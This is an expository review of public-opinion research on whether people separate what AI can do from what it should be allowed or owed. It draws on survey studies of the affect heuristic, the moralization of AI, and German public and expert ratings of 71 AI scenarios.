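# Whether people separate what AI can be from what it ought to be when asked for their preferences

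## The two questions and the three possible answers

Pollsters and researchers ask the public two kinds of questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Some are about facts and forecasts, such as what AI can do, whether it will drive cars, and whether a chatbot feels anything. Others are about values, such as what people should let AI do and whether they would owe anything to a machine that could suffer. Respondents may not treat these as separate questions. For example, someone who dislikes AI may say that it cannot judge a criminal case fairly and that no court should let it try. They may have thought about each question separately, or both answers may simply express their dislike.

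The wording of a survey item can itself blur the difference between what AI can be and what it ought to be, because people can give the same answer for different reasons that the researcher doesn't see. One example is the statement "AI should be able to understand emotions", which is close to what Mays and Novozhilova (2026) studied in *AI humanizers, pragmatists, skeptics* when they looked at which capabilities people think AI should be able to have. One person might agree because chatbots are already so good that they can probably do this, using "should" as in "the parcel should arrive tomorrow". Another might agree because a chatbot that noticed distress would be a better chatbot. A third might mean that companies should be free to build and sell such a chatbot, and a fourth that any machine giving advice to unhappy people has a duty to understand them. People might also disagree for different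 reasons. Some think the technology will never understand emotions, while others fear that it will do so very well and that employers will use it against their staff.

### Eight kinds of judgment

A capacity judgment is a belief about what AI is, can do, could become or will do. There are four kinds.

- What AI does now. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Read the Room?*, asked 200 US adults to think of the most advanced AI agents they knew of and to rate, among other things, how far those agents recognise human emotion and respond to it appropriately.
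- What AI could do in principle. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, report the 2024 wave of a long-running US survey known as AIMS. In its nationally representative sample 35% said that sentient AI (AI with feelings such as pleasure or pain) is possible, 25% said that it is not, and 40% were unsure.
- What AI will do. Participants in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rated how likely 71 developments were within a decade. They most expected AI to drive cars independently, at +68.9%, and least expected it to help people have better relationships, at −46.3%.
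- What AI seems to be. Psychologists call this mind perception: how far people attribute agency (planning, self-control) and experience (feeling, pain) to something. In the AIMS sample 17% said that sentient AI already exists.

The gap between 17% and 35% is one reason to keep the kinds apart, since "it is here" and "it could exist" are different claims. But they are not always independent. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 and asked which tasks an AI would need subjective experience (perceiving and feeling from its own point of view) to do as well as a skilled human. 24% said it would need this to write a top-40 song, 61% to act as a fair judge, and 68% to serve as a therapist. So a respondent who says that AI cannot be a good therapist may be reporting a view about performance or about consciousness.

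An entitlement judgment is a belief about what people should allow AI to do (a role or an authority) or what they owe it (protection or rights). It also comes in four kinds.

- What outcome would be good. The participants who forecast the 71 developments also rated each one as positive or negative. This is the loosest of the four, because a person can welcome a result without wanting AI to have any particular role in bringing it about.
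- What people may use AI for. Mathur and colleagues described, for example, an agent that monitors a hospital patient's emotional state and alerts the care team to severe distress. Respondents said whether they would seek the service out, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad that it existed for others.
- What AI itself is obliged to do. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, asked 432 US adults how each party should behave in relationships such as teacher and student or customer and seller. In some versions one party was a superintelligent AI.
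- What people owe AI. Moral concern for an AI's well-being belongs here, and *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers earlier waves of AIMS, found more of it among Americans in 2023 than in 2021.

Some items would fit neither list. For example, a survey might ask whether AI can operate in the public's best interest. The question uses "can", but answering it requires deciding what the public's best interest is. If answers to such an item correlate with approval of AI, the wording may have produced part of the correlation.

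### Why one pair does not settle another

Four kinds on each side make sixteen possible pairs, and a result about one pair does not carry over to the rest. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, how likely people thought a development was had no significant association with how good they thought it would be. For example, participants gave misuse of AI by criminals one of the highest likelihood scores, +67.7%, though presumably few of them wanted it. This result concerns forecasts and desirability, which most people have long practice in keeping apart.

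Many ethical theories hold that only beings that can feel have moral standing. Someone who sees no connection between what AI will do and what would be good may therefore still see a very close one between AI consciousness and AI rights. Evidence that people separate their forecasts from their wishes does not count against that connection, and evidence for the connection would not show that people confuse their forecasts with their wishes.

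People also support some entitlements for an AI and not others, even when its capacity is held fixed. Dreksler and colleagues told respondents to suppose they were confident an AI system had subjective experience, and then asked what should follow.

- About 77% agreed that the system should be held accountable for its actions.
- About 48% agreed that the law should protect it from harm and mistreatment.
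- About 36% agreed that it should have some civil and political rights.

In a separate set of questions, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such a system, and 31% disagreed. When asked to suppose the same fact about AI, people broadly supported its having duties, showed much less support for its having rights, and were divided on whether it should exist.

These respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. When Pauketat and colleagues ran the same questionnaire on Prolific and on a nationally representative panel, the two samples differed on 82% of the items. For example, support for banning the development of sentient AI was 57% on Prolific and 66% on the panel. A 9-point difference would still leave most of the 41-point gap between accountability and political rights.

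Approval also varies between uses of AI within a single field. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) contrasts AI that assists radiologists, which people may widely embrace, with AI that makes treatment decisions on its own, which they strongly oppose. In law, acceptance is moderate for AI that analyses crime patterns and very low for AI that determines prison sentences. Approval also depends on who would use the AI. Mathur and colleagues found that respondents were far more supportive of socially intelligent agents being available to other people than of using them themselves.

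### Collapse, separation and inferential link

There are three views of how people's answers about AI's capacity relate to their answers about its entitlement. A respondent considering a proposal that AI should decide prison sentences can illustrate all three.

The view this report calls collapse is that both answers express a single underlying approval or disapproval of AI. For example, a respondent who dislikes AI says "it could not do this fairly" when asked about ability and "it should not be allowed" when asked about permission.

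Separation is the view that a respondent makes two judgments, one about what AI can be and one about what it ought to be, and that neither determines the other. She may think that AI would sentence defendants more consistently than human judges and still hold that only a person should send another person to prison. She could also change her mind about AI's consistency without changing her view of who should decide.

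If the link is inferential, a person has two distinct judgments and treats one as a reason for the other. She might oppose AI sentencing, for example, because she believes that software cannot tell real remorse from pretense. If she came to believe that it could, she would have less reason to object. People can also reason from ability to duty, as in the principle that "ought implies can", which holds that a person is obliged to do something only if they are able to do it.

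More than one of these views can be true of the same person. A respondent might treat the two questions as one when asked about AI in general, keep them apart when asked for a forecast, and use the answer to one to answer the other when asked about machines that feel pain. Research has to establish which view describes which pair of judgments, and for how many people.

### Why agreement between answers is not enough

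The obvious test is whether the answers go together, which is usually measured by a correlation, a number between −1 and +1. At +1, two sets of answers rise and fall together exactly; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), academic AI experts and members of the public rated the likelihood of the same 71 developments, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.734. The two groups mostly thought the same developments were likely, but there were exceptions, such as the statement that AI will destroy humanity, which the public rated as more likely than the experts did.

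That number is a comparison across topics, whereas collapse is a claim about people. If collapse occurs, people who rate AI's ability highly will tend to rate its entitlement highly too, because the same approval underlies both ratings. The lack of association between likelihood and desirability reported above also comes from comparing topics, so enthusiasts may still rate everything as both likelier and better than sceptics do.

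When answers to several questions correlate across people, researchers often explain the pattern by a latent factor, an unobserved attitude that they infer from the correlation. Suppose that people who call AI competent also tend to call it trustworthy, useful and fit for more authority. A statistician can summarise this by supposing that each person has a general level of favour towards AI that raises or lowers all four answers. *Network Structure Explains the Impact of Attitudes on Voting Decisions* (2017) points out that such a model has to assume that the attitude is the common cause of the separate answers, which is the statistical form of collapse. Models with one factor fitted the data poorly for the attitudes to political candidates that the paper examined. This suggests that a single factor should not be taken for granted even where people have strong feelings, though it is not evidence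 about AI.

A good fit would not prove collapse either. *Three representations of the Ising model* (2016) deals with yes-or-no answers and shows that three quite different mechanisms can yield mathematically equivalent models:

- A hidden common cause can drive all the answers, as collapse supposes.
- The answers can influence one another directly, as they would under an inferential link.
- The answers can be unrelated in the population and become related through the choice of whom to study.

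The last of these is the least intuitive. Imagine a survey panel that people join if they either expect a great deal of AI or approve of it strongly. Members with low expectations will mostly be strong approvers, since otherwise they would not have joined, so expectation and approval will appear negatively correlated. In the wider population the two might be unrelated, as we would expect if people separate what AI can be from what it ought to be.

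A better test is to change one thing and watch the other. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) names experimental manipulation of a single element as one way to tell a hidden common cause from beliefs that act on each other. If a general attitude produces both answers, altering one belief by itself should leave the other where it was. If one belief supports the other, the change should spread. Applied to AI, the three views make these predictions:

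| What the experimenter changes | Collapse | Separation | Inferential link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about AI, with no news about its abilities | Both answers move, in the same direction | Either answer can move without the other | Capacity answer stays, and so does any entitlement answer that rests on it |
| Information about one ability, with feelings held steady | Entitlement answer stays | Capacity answer moves alone | Capacity answer moves, and so do the entitlements for which that ability is a reason |
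| A moral argument about one use of AI that does not mention ability | Both answers move, if the argument changes the general feeling | Entitlement answer moves alone | Entitlement answer moves; capacity answer stays if the reasoning runs only from ability to entitlement |

The test in the middle row is the hardest to carry out, because learning what AI can do usually also changes how people feel about it. A person who reads that AI detects tumours accurately may become more willing to let it read scans because accuracy is a good reason to, or simply because they now like AI more. Asking about more than one entitlement helps distinguish these explanations. Someone who reasons from accuracy should become more willing to let AI read scans but not to grant it legal rights, while someone who simply likes AI more should become more willing to do both.

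The direction of the change can also help, because a reason does not always favour AI. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. A person who became convinced that some AI could feel might therefore want both stronger legal protection for it and a stronger rule against building any more. Both preferences could follow from that one belief. A change in overall approval of AI would not easily explain them, because it should raise support for one and lower support for the other.

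According to *What does the public think about AI*, a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI, public opinion will shape both where AI policy goes and where it ought to go. Some organisations already ask the public for input when setting rules for how AI behaves. If collapse is right, organisers who ask about AI's abilities will mostly measure approval a second time. If there is an inferential link, they could find out which factual beliefs a proposed rule depends on. Under separation, they would know that correcting those beliefs will not change what people want.

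## The view that people hold one overall attitude toward AI

Collapse, the view that people hold one overall attitude toward AI, is the simplest of the three views. Few people have any way to check whether software could sentence a defendant fairly, but most have some feeling about AI and can answer from that. Most of the evidence that people answer factual questions this way comes from older experiments on other technologies. A recent study of moral opposition to AI provides the evidence that many Americans have a single attitude toward it.

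### Judging facts from feelings

Psychologists call it the affect heuristic when people judge the risks, benefits and other facts about a thing by how they feel about it. The idea grew out of the finding that people tend to rate riskier things as less beneficial. For example, they tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. This was puzzling because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless, so among the technologies that remain, risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two different measures and linked it to a person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high,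 and people who disliked it did the reverse.

That correlation could also arise if people who are asked about risk subtract the benefit and report the difference. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test whether feelings play a part, described in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, for risk and for benefit to Australian society. For 28 of them a clock on the screen allowed 5.2 seconds per rating, while the other 26 took as long as they liked. The researchers expected that hurry would leave less room for weighing pros and cons, and so make students rely more on feeling. The inverse relation was indeed stronger under time pressure, on each of three measures:

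| Correlation between judged risk and judged benefit | Hurried | Unhurried |
|---|---|---|
| Across items, using the group's average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Across items, within one person (average) | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, for one item (average) | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The difference in the middle row was only borderline significant. The bottom row is the most relevant to collapse, because collapse is a claim about how people differ. If feelings drive both ratings, students who like alcohol should rate it as both safer and more beneficial than other students do. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.71 among the hurried students and 0.07 among the unhurried.

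People often answer surveys quickly, so the hurried students may be the better guide to polls about AI. Finucane and colleagues suggest that speed may also have mattered in the 1994 study, whose participants rated items quickly as part of a longer session and showed stronger correlations for many of them. But the unhurried students' ratings of risk and benefit were nearly unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.12, which is hard to explain if people have only a general feeling to report.

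In the second experiment, 219 University of Oregon students (the paper also gives the number as 213) rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student's texts presented only high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant, but left out its advantages as a source of electricity. Among students who read it, the average rating of risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

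These averages hide a lot of variation. Each student read three texts, making 657 cases, and the text had its intended effect on the rating of what it described in only half of them. In that half, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, did not change in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%. So both ratings moved as predicted in about 150 of the 657 cases.

The average effect has been replicated. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the same texts. The average changes in the rating that each text did not discuss were as follows:

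| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | −0.14 |

The last row is an exception. Readers accepted that the benefits were low but did not rate the technology as riskier. They would have done so if any bad news lowered their general feeling about it. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about benefits may provoke weaker feelings than news about risks, or that people know useless technologies are seldom dangerous.

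They also point out that neither experiment shows that feeling connects the two judgments. Some readers may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Others may infer one judgment from the other. For example, someone who learns that the government keeps regulators at every nuclear plant might infer that it thinks the plants are worth the trouble. Such inferences would produce the same results.

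People also seem to differ in how closely they tie risk to benefit. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) reported an inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in social, health and economic matters. It made no difference whether people made their judgments jointly or separately. The strength of the relation was related to cognitive reflection, the ability to stop and check a first intuitive answer.

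None of this research was about AI, and it measured judgments of risk and benefit rather than capacity and entitlement. But judging benefit is fairly close to judging capacity, since saying that nuclear power benefits society is partly a claim about what it can supply. If a reassuring paragraph about safety can raise people's judgment of nuclear power's benefits, then a reassuring paragraph about, for example, a defendant's right to appeal an AI's sentence might raise their opinion of how well AI can sentence. This analogy is the best reason to take seriously the view that people hold one overall attitude toward AI.

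### One moral attitude to several uses of AI

People can merge the questions of what AI can be and what it ought to be only if they have a general attitude toward AI that could answer both. De Mello and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* that many opponents of AI have such an attitude, and that it is moral. They use "moralization" to mean coming to treat something as a matter of right and wrong rather than of costs and benefits.

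The researchers first measured how much moral language appeared in news headlines from 2018 to 2024 in COCA, a large collection of US media texts. Marginal Revolution's summary of the research, *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, gives the number of headlines as 69,890. The level of moral language about AI was comparable to, and somewhat higher than, the levels for vaccines and genetically modified organisms. It rose after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. Headlines show how journalists write about AI, so the argument about public attitudes depends on the surveys that followed.

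In three surveys, representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, among them AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the application, between 6% and 44% opposed it. The researchers then looked for three signs that an objection is moral:

- Consequence insensitivity: the person would still object if the application proved beneficial.
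- Quantity insensitivity: a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism: it is wrong everywhere, whatever people in a particular country think of it.

Most opponents showed these signs, so proof that AI works well would not change what many of them want. But opponents are a minority of the public, and those who showed these signs can make up no more than 44% of the public for the most unpopular application and 6% for the least unpopular.

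The details of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* have changed as the paper has grown. An early version, with two studies, reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for AI art, companionship and legal AI, but apparently not for chatbots, the fourth application. A later two-study version dropped that distinction and stressed that most participants did not oppose AI at all. The four-study version added the headlines, a test of behaviour and the range of 6% to 44%.

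The finding that matters most for collapse comes from De Mello and colleagues, who compared statistical explanations for the pattern of moral attitudes across AI applications and found that a single latent factor did best. People who moralized AI art also tended to moralize legal AI and AI companions, strongly enough that one general tendency summarised their answers better than separate attitudes to each application could.

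The tendency also lasts, so it is unlikely to be a passing mood. The researchers invited earlier participants back, after 75 days in one case and 573 in the other, for a grading task in which using AI would have been to their advantage. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher (a measure of how widely scores vary) used AI 42% less. The effect may not have been purely moral, because participants who doubted that AI could grade well would also have avoided it.

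### What the single factor joins together

The factor combines moral attitudes toward different uses of AI, and all of these attitudes are entitlement judgments. The paper's abstract mentions no question about what AI is able to do. Two people who equally condemn AI art, legal AI and AI companions would get the same moralization score, even if one believed AI performs very well in all three roles and the other believed it performs badly. The result is good evidence that people hold a general moral stance toward AI, but not that beliefs about AI's abilities are part of that stance.

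To test whether people hold one overall attitude toward AI, researchers would have to ask the same people for their moral judgments about AI and for ratings of how well it could paint, draft a legal argument or keep someone company, then run a factor analysis on all the answers together. If people hold a single attitude, one factor should fit the answers about as well as two. If they judge ability separately, the answers about ability should form their own factor, though it might still correlate with the moral one.

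Even a good fit would not show whether moral attitudes come before the rationalizations. The early version presented the single factor as support for the idea that they do, and that they shape those rationalizations. The four-study version describes the factor more cautiously, as a generalized moral sentiment, which is the safer reading.

One result in the study does bear on beliefs about what AI can do. When de Mello and colleagues analysed people's explanations, those who moralized AI typically justified their opposition in practical terms. Suppose someone says AI should not draft legal documents because it makes too many mistakes, but also says she would object even if it proved beneficial. A defender of the view that people hold one overall attitude will say that her remark about mistakes expresses disapproval and is not an assessment of the software. This is plausible, and it is the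 closest the study comes to showing that disapproval affects judgments of what AI can do.

But she may have two separate objections. A person can believe that a colleague is bad at his job and also that he got it dishonestly, and proof of his competence would remove only the first complaint. People with several reasons often give the one they expect a stranger to accept, which for technology is usually the practical one. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know whether moral opponents underrate AI's abilities compared with equally knowledgeable people who have no moral objection.

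Consequence insensitivity supports the view that people hold one overall attitude toward AI less than it first appears to. It counts clearly against an inferential link, at least for these respondents, because good news about AI would not change their answer about what people should allow. But someone who says "I would still object if it turned out to be beneficial" is treating the two questions as separate. As the separation view predicts, she grants for the sake of argument that AI does well and keeps her view of whether anyone should use it.

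A defender of this view could reply that the respondent has not really granted anything and is only repeating her dislike. A hypothetical question about benefit in general cannot easily rule this out. Asking about specific levels of performance, as researchers did in a survey of 940 occupations, could provide more direct evidence, as could experiments on whether immoral acts seem impossible to people.

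### Why acceptance varies so much between applications

People readily accept some uses of AI and reject others, which may seem odd if they hold one overall attitude toward it. The widest survey of this variation is by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, a later version of *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* The survey covered 100 ways of using or treating AI. Each of the 589 US adults who took part rated 12 of them from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

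Average ratings ranged from 1.31, for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, to 6.01, for thanking an AI assistant and treating it with courtesy. Letting AI determine criminal sentences without human review averaged 1.85, and letting a robot perform surgery with no human doctor present averaged 1.90. Differences between applications accounted for 36.7% of the variation in people's ratings.

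Participants also ticked which of five descriptions fitted each application: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability. Eriksson and colleagues found that these five together predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between applications, while risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%. The five were fairly independent, with an average absolute correlation of 0.26. For example, people regarded a romantic relationship with a robot as extremely unnatural but only moderately risky. On this account, which the researchers call a predictive moral framework, people judge each application by its features, which leaves little for a general liking or disliking of AI to explain.

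One reply from defenders of the one-attitude view is that a general attitude can raise or lower all of a person's ratings without changing their order. For example, an enthusiast might give AI sentencing a 3 and AI help with office emails a 7, while a sceptic gives them a 1 and a 5. Both rate the two applications four points apart, but the enthusiast is two points more favourable on each. The moralization study found this pattern, with opposition ranging from 6% to 44% across applications while a single factor still fitted the data best.

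The study by Eriksson and colleagues also shows some sign of a general attitude toward AI. People with more personal experience of AI found its applications more acceptable overall, but the correlation was modest (0.22), and experience is only a rough proxy for liking AI. The 63.3% of variation that did not come from differences between applications may partly reflect a general attitude, but it also includes disagreements about particular uses and noise.

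The 20 questions about how people should treat AI are harder to explain with one overall attitude. On average, participants found it acceptable for an institution to respect an AI's requests about its working conditions (4.17), and more acceptable for an organisation to shut down an AI that claims to be conscious and asks to go on existing (5.24). If both answers depended on one attitude toward AI, people who like AI should favour the first and oppose the second. Averages cannot show whether they do, but a general attitude by itself would not explain why participants lean toward accepting both.

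Another answer is that people choose among the five descriptions according to whether they already approve of an application. A person who finds AI sentencing repugnant may tick "risky" and "dishonest" and leave "creates benefit" blank for that reason alone. To address this, Eriksson and colleagues split the people who rated each application into those who found it acceptable and those who did not, then averaged the two groups' descriptions with equal weight. The descriptions then predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half of the original figure. Some of that drop may be noise, because only about 70 people rated each application, and very few of them can have accepted the least popular ones. The remaining relationship is still considerable, and approval cannot easily account for it.

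The two groups largely agreed about which applications were risky (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability (0.66), but they agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). Benefit is the description closest to a judgment of what AI can do, so a defender of collapse can fairly argue that approval seems to matter most for the kind of judgment the theory is about. But thinking that an application does some good is also a reason to accept it. The study recorded both judgments in one sitting and changed neither, so it cannot show which came first.

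The defender can also claim that people have a separate feeling about each application of AI instead of one attitude toward AI as a whole. This is closer to the original proposal by Finucane and colleagues, who expected people to feel differently about nuclear power and natural gas. It easily explains the variation between applications, and dislike of AI sentencing could still produce both the capacity answer and the entitlement answer about it. But researchers could no longer predict someone's answers about a particular use from their feeling about AI in general, and would have to test for collapse one application at a time.

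## The view that people keep expectation and approval apart

The German survey of 71 possible AI developments asked separately whether each would happen and whether it would be good, which comes close to testing whether people merge the two judgments about each application. Among the public, the two answers were almost unrelated. This is the best evidence that people separate what they expect of AI from what they want, but it is weaker than it looks because two opposite tendencies in the data nearly cancel out.

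### How the survey worked

Philipp Brauner and four colleagues at RWTH Aachen University ran the survey. They analysed the public's answers in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* and compared them with those of AI researchers in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. The comparison appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, but the expert figures below come from the August 2025 draft.

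A survey company recruited 1,354 adults who roughly matched the German population in age, gender, region and social status. The researchers dropped anyone who did not finish, failed an attention check or answered far too quickly, which left 1,100. They also wrote to about 450 AI researchers and kept 119 of those who replied. Most of these worked in Germany, and 11 said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

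Each person rated 15 scenarios, which a computer drew at random from the 71. Every scenario completed the phrase "In 10 years, AI…", with endings such as "teaches students" or "runs companies". For each one, participants used six-point scales to answer these questions:

- Likelihood: will this happen within the next ten years?
- Risk: how risky is it for you personally?
- Benefit: how useful is it?
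- Value: assuming it comes true, would you consider it positive or negative?

The scales had no midpoint, so nobody could give a neutral answer. The researchers converted the ratings to a range from −100% to +100%. They also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out because they nearly duplicated the answers about personal risk.

Half of the public respondents finished the survey in under 9.8 minutes, which left them less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings even if they did nothing else. The survey therefore recorded quick reactions, and the affect heuristic should be strongest when people react quickly.

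### Developments that people expect and dislike

The researchers first averaged the public's ratings of each scenario. Across the 71 scenarios, average likelihood and value had a correlation of only 0.054, and the researchers concluded that the two are "not coupled". The public rated 32 scenarios as likely and negative, 23 as unlikely and negative, 11 as likely and positive, and 5 as unlikely and positive.

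| In 10 years, AI… | Likelihood | Value |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7% | −66.1% |
| supervises our private life | +55.6% | −50.6% |
| controls what messages we receive | +51.9% | −40.7% |
| promotes innovation | +45.7% | +16.3% |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7% | −33.5% |
| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | +24.5% | −45.5% |
| administers justice in legal matters | −28.7% | −43.3% |

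People thought AI was as likely to destroy many jobs as to promote innovation, but they welcomed only the innovation. They disliked AI in personnel departments about as much as AI in courtrooms, yet they expected it in personnel departments and doubted it would be used in courtrooms, with likelihood ratings 53 points apart. If dislike of an application determined whether people expected it, those ratings should have been similar. The gap is therefore a problem even for the version of collapse in which people have a separate feeling about each application.

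The correlation of 0.054 is imprecise, however. With only 71 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.18 to 0.28, so there could be a modest link. The result also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. If they had replaced surveillance and crime with pleasant things that AI already does, likelihood and value would have correlated more strongly.

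### People who expect more do not approve more

A comparison between people is a more direct test of collapse. The researchers averaged each participant's ratings over the 15 scenarios and checked whether those who expected more from AI also approved of it more. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* gives these correlations:

| Correlation between people's average ratings | Public | Experts |
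|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and value | 0.039 | 0.393 |
| Likelihood and risk | 0.212 | 0.144 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.143 | 0.401 |
| Risk and benefit | −0.639 | −0.295 |
| Risk and value | −0.749 | −0.418 |
| Benefit and value | 0.869 | 0.712 |

For the public, the interval around the first figure is narrow, from −0.02 to 0.10. Germans who expect most of these developments to happen are hardly more likely to welcome them than those who expect few to.

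The public's ratings of risk, benefit and value, by contrast, are closely related. People who see more risk tend to see much less benefit, and those who see more benefit nearly always give higher value ratings. One general attitude toward AI could explain all three ratings fairly well. So people seem to merge some of their judgments about AI, but they kept their forecasts largely separate from these ratings, even though they gave both within the same few minutes.

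The signs of the correlations also count against a single attitude. People who rated the scenarios as more likely saw both more risk and more benefit, and liking for AI cannot produce this pattern if it drives all four ratings. It would raise benefit and lower risk. If it also raised likelihood, people who gave higher likelihood ratings should see less risk. If it lowered likelihood, because most of the scenarios are unpleasant and people who like AI doubt that they will happen, people who gave higher likelihood ratings should see less benefit.

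Believing that AI is powerful could lead people to expect both more benefit and more harm from it. Someone who thinks AI will soon choose whom companies hire may expect it to save time and also to discriminate, while someone who thinks AI is mostly hype will expect less of both.

Among the experts, by contrast, those who expected more also approved more, with a correlation of 0.393 (interval 0.23 to 0.54). So the ability to separate forecasts from wishes does not seem to come with knowledge of AI. People who expect useful things from AI may be more likely to choose a career in it, or working on it may make people more hopeful and more confident. However, the experts' ratings of risk and benefit were less closely related than the public's. Speed is unlikely to explain this, because the experts took 9.5 minutes, about as long as the public, though the public also had several personality scales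 to complete.

### How two links can cancel out

A correlation near zero can mean that two things are unrelated, or that they are connected in two ways that offset each other. The published correlations for the public suggest the second explanation.

Perceived risk and benefit together account for about 82% of the differences between people in how much they value AI. Because the two are themselves related, the question is how strongly each predicts value when the other stays fixed. The standard formula for two predictors gives these weights:

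- Risk: (−0.749 + 0.639 × 0.869) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) ≈ −0.33
- Benefit: (0.869 − 0.639 × 0.749) ÷ (1 − 0.639²) ≈ 0.66

The first weight means that, of two people who see equal benefit, the one who sees one standard deviation more risk will on average give a value rating a third of a standard deviation lower.

Expectation can be linked to approval through perceived risk and perceived benefit. People who expect more see more risk, which predicts lower value (0.212 × −0.33 ≈ −0.07). They also see more benefit, which predicts higher value (0.143 × 0.66 ≈ 0.09). The two products sum to about 0.025, close to the observed 0.039.

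A link between expectation and approval appears when either perceived risk or perceived benefit is held constant. The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.31 between likelihood and value among people who see the same amount of risk, so those who expect more approve more. Among people who see the same amount of benefit, the correlation is about −0.17, so those who expect more approve less.

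With an inferential link, a person might predict what AI will do, work out what good and harm would follow, and approve or disapprove on that basis. Changing her forecast could then raise or lower her approval, depending on whether she now expects more benefit or more harm. For example, a report that AI will soon carry out most medical diagnoses might raise one person's approval and lower another's, leaving the average unchanged.

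But the arithmetic does not show that people reason this way. People gave all their ratings in a single sitting, and someone might first decide that AI is dangerous and then conclude that it must be powerful. The links between likelihood and the other ratings are also weak, and a habit of choosing the high end of every scale could explain part of these links. The calculation does establish that the near-zero correlation alone does not show that the two judgments are unconnected.

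For the experts, the same calculation predicts a correlation of about 0.23, mostly because those who expect more see much more benefit. The observed correlation was 0.393. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 119 experts, or to a tendency among them to expect what they hope for.

How far the two links cancel also depends on how much people care about risk. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, gave the same 71 scenarios to small groups in Germany (52 people) and China (60). In their value ratings, the German participants gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (0.715 against −0.337), while the Chinese participants weighted them almost equally (0.484 against −0.463). If expectation were related to risk and benefit in both groups as it is in the large German sample, the predicted link between expectation and approval would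 be slightly positive for the Germans (0.03) and slightly negative for the Chinese (−0.03). Both groups were convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach, so the weights may not hold for either country.

### What an average can hide

Another weakness of the comparison between people is that it uses each person's average over 15 scenarios, some attractive and some alarming. Suppose Anna likes AI, Ben does not, and both base their predictions on their feelings. Anna says that AI will improve our health (+60%) and will not destroy humanity (−60%). Ben says the opposite. Their likelihood ratings both average zero, so the analysis would show no difference between their expectations, even though their feelings determined every answer.

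The gap between experts and the public shows that this is a real possibility. Experts were more favourable to AI overall, and their forecasts differed most from the public's for good developments. For the ten scenarios the public liked best, such as AI improving health or preventing crime, the public's likelihood ratings averaged 37 points lower than the experts'. For the ten it liked least, they averaged only 8 points lower. The public rated some alarming developments much more likely than the experts did. For example, it gave AI escaping human control a rating of +18.1%, while the experts gave it −24.2%.

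This is what we would expect if people who dislike AI doubted good news about it and believed bad news. But experts also know more about the technology, and they may be right that AI will be more useful and easier to control than the public thinks. A better test would check, for each scenario, whether the people who would welcome it most also think it most likely. About 230 members of the public rated each scenario, and the researchers have published the raw data, so the test would not require a new survey.

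Some of the value ratings also suggest that general feeling affected the answers. Participants had to assume that each development came true before judging it, an instruction that should itself help them to keep value apart from likelihood. Yet the public gave negative ratings to several outcomes that most people would presumably want:

| In 10 years, AI… | Public: likelihood | Public: value | Experts: value |
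|---|---|---|---|
| creates many jobs | −30.5% | −4.9% | +44.0% |
| increases social justice | −38.8% | −8.6% | +14.6% |
| increases the wealth of many people | −18.4% | −9.5% | +38.9% |
| helps us to have better relationships | −46.3% | −31.6% | +5.9% |

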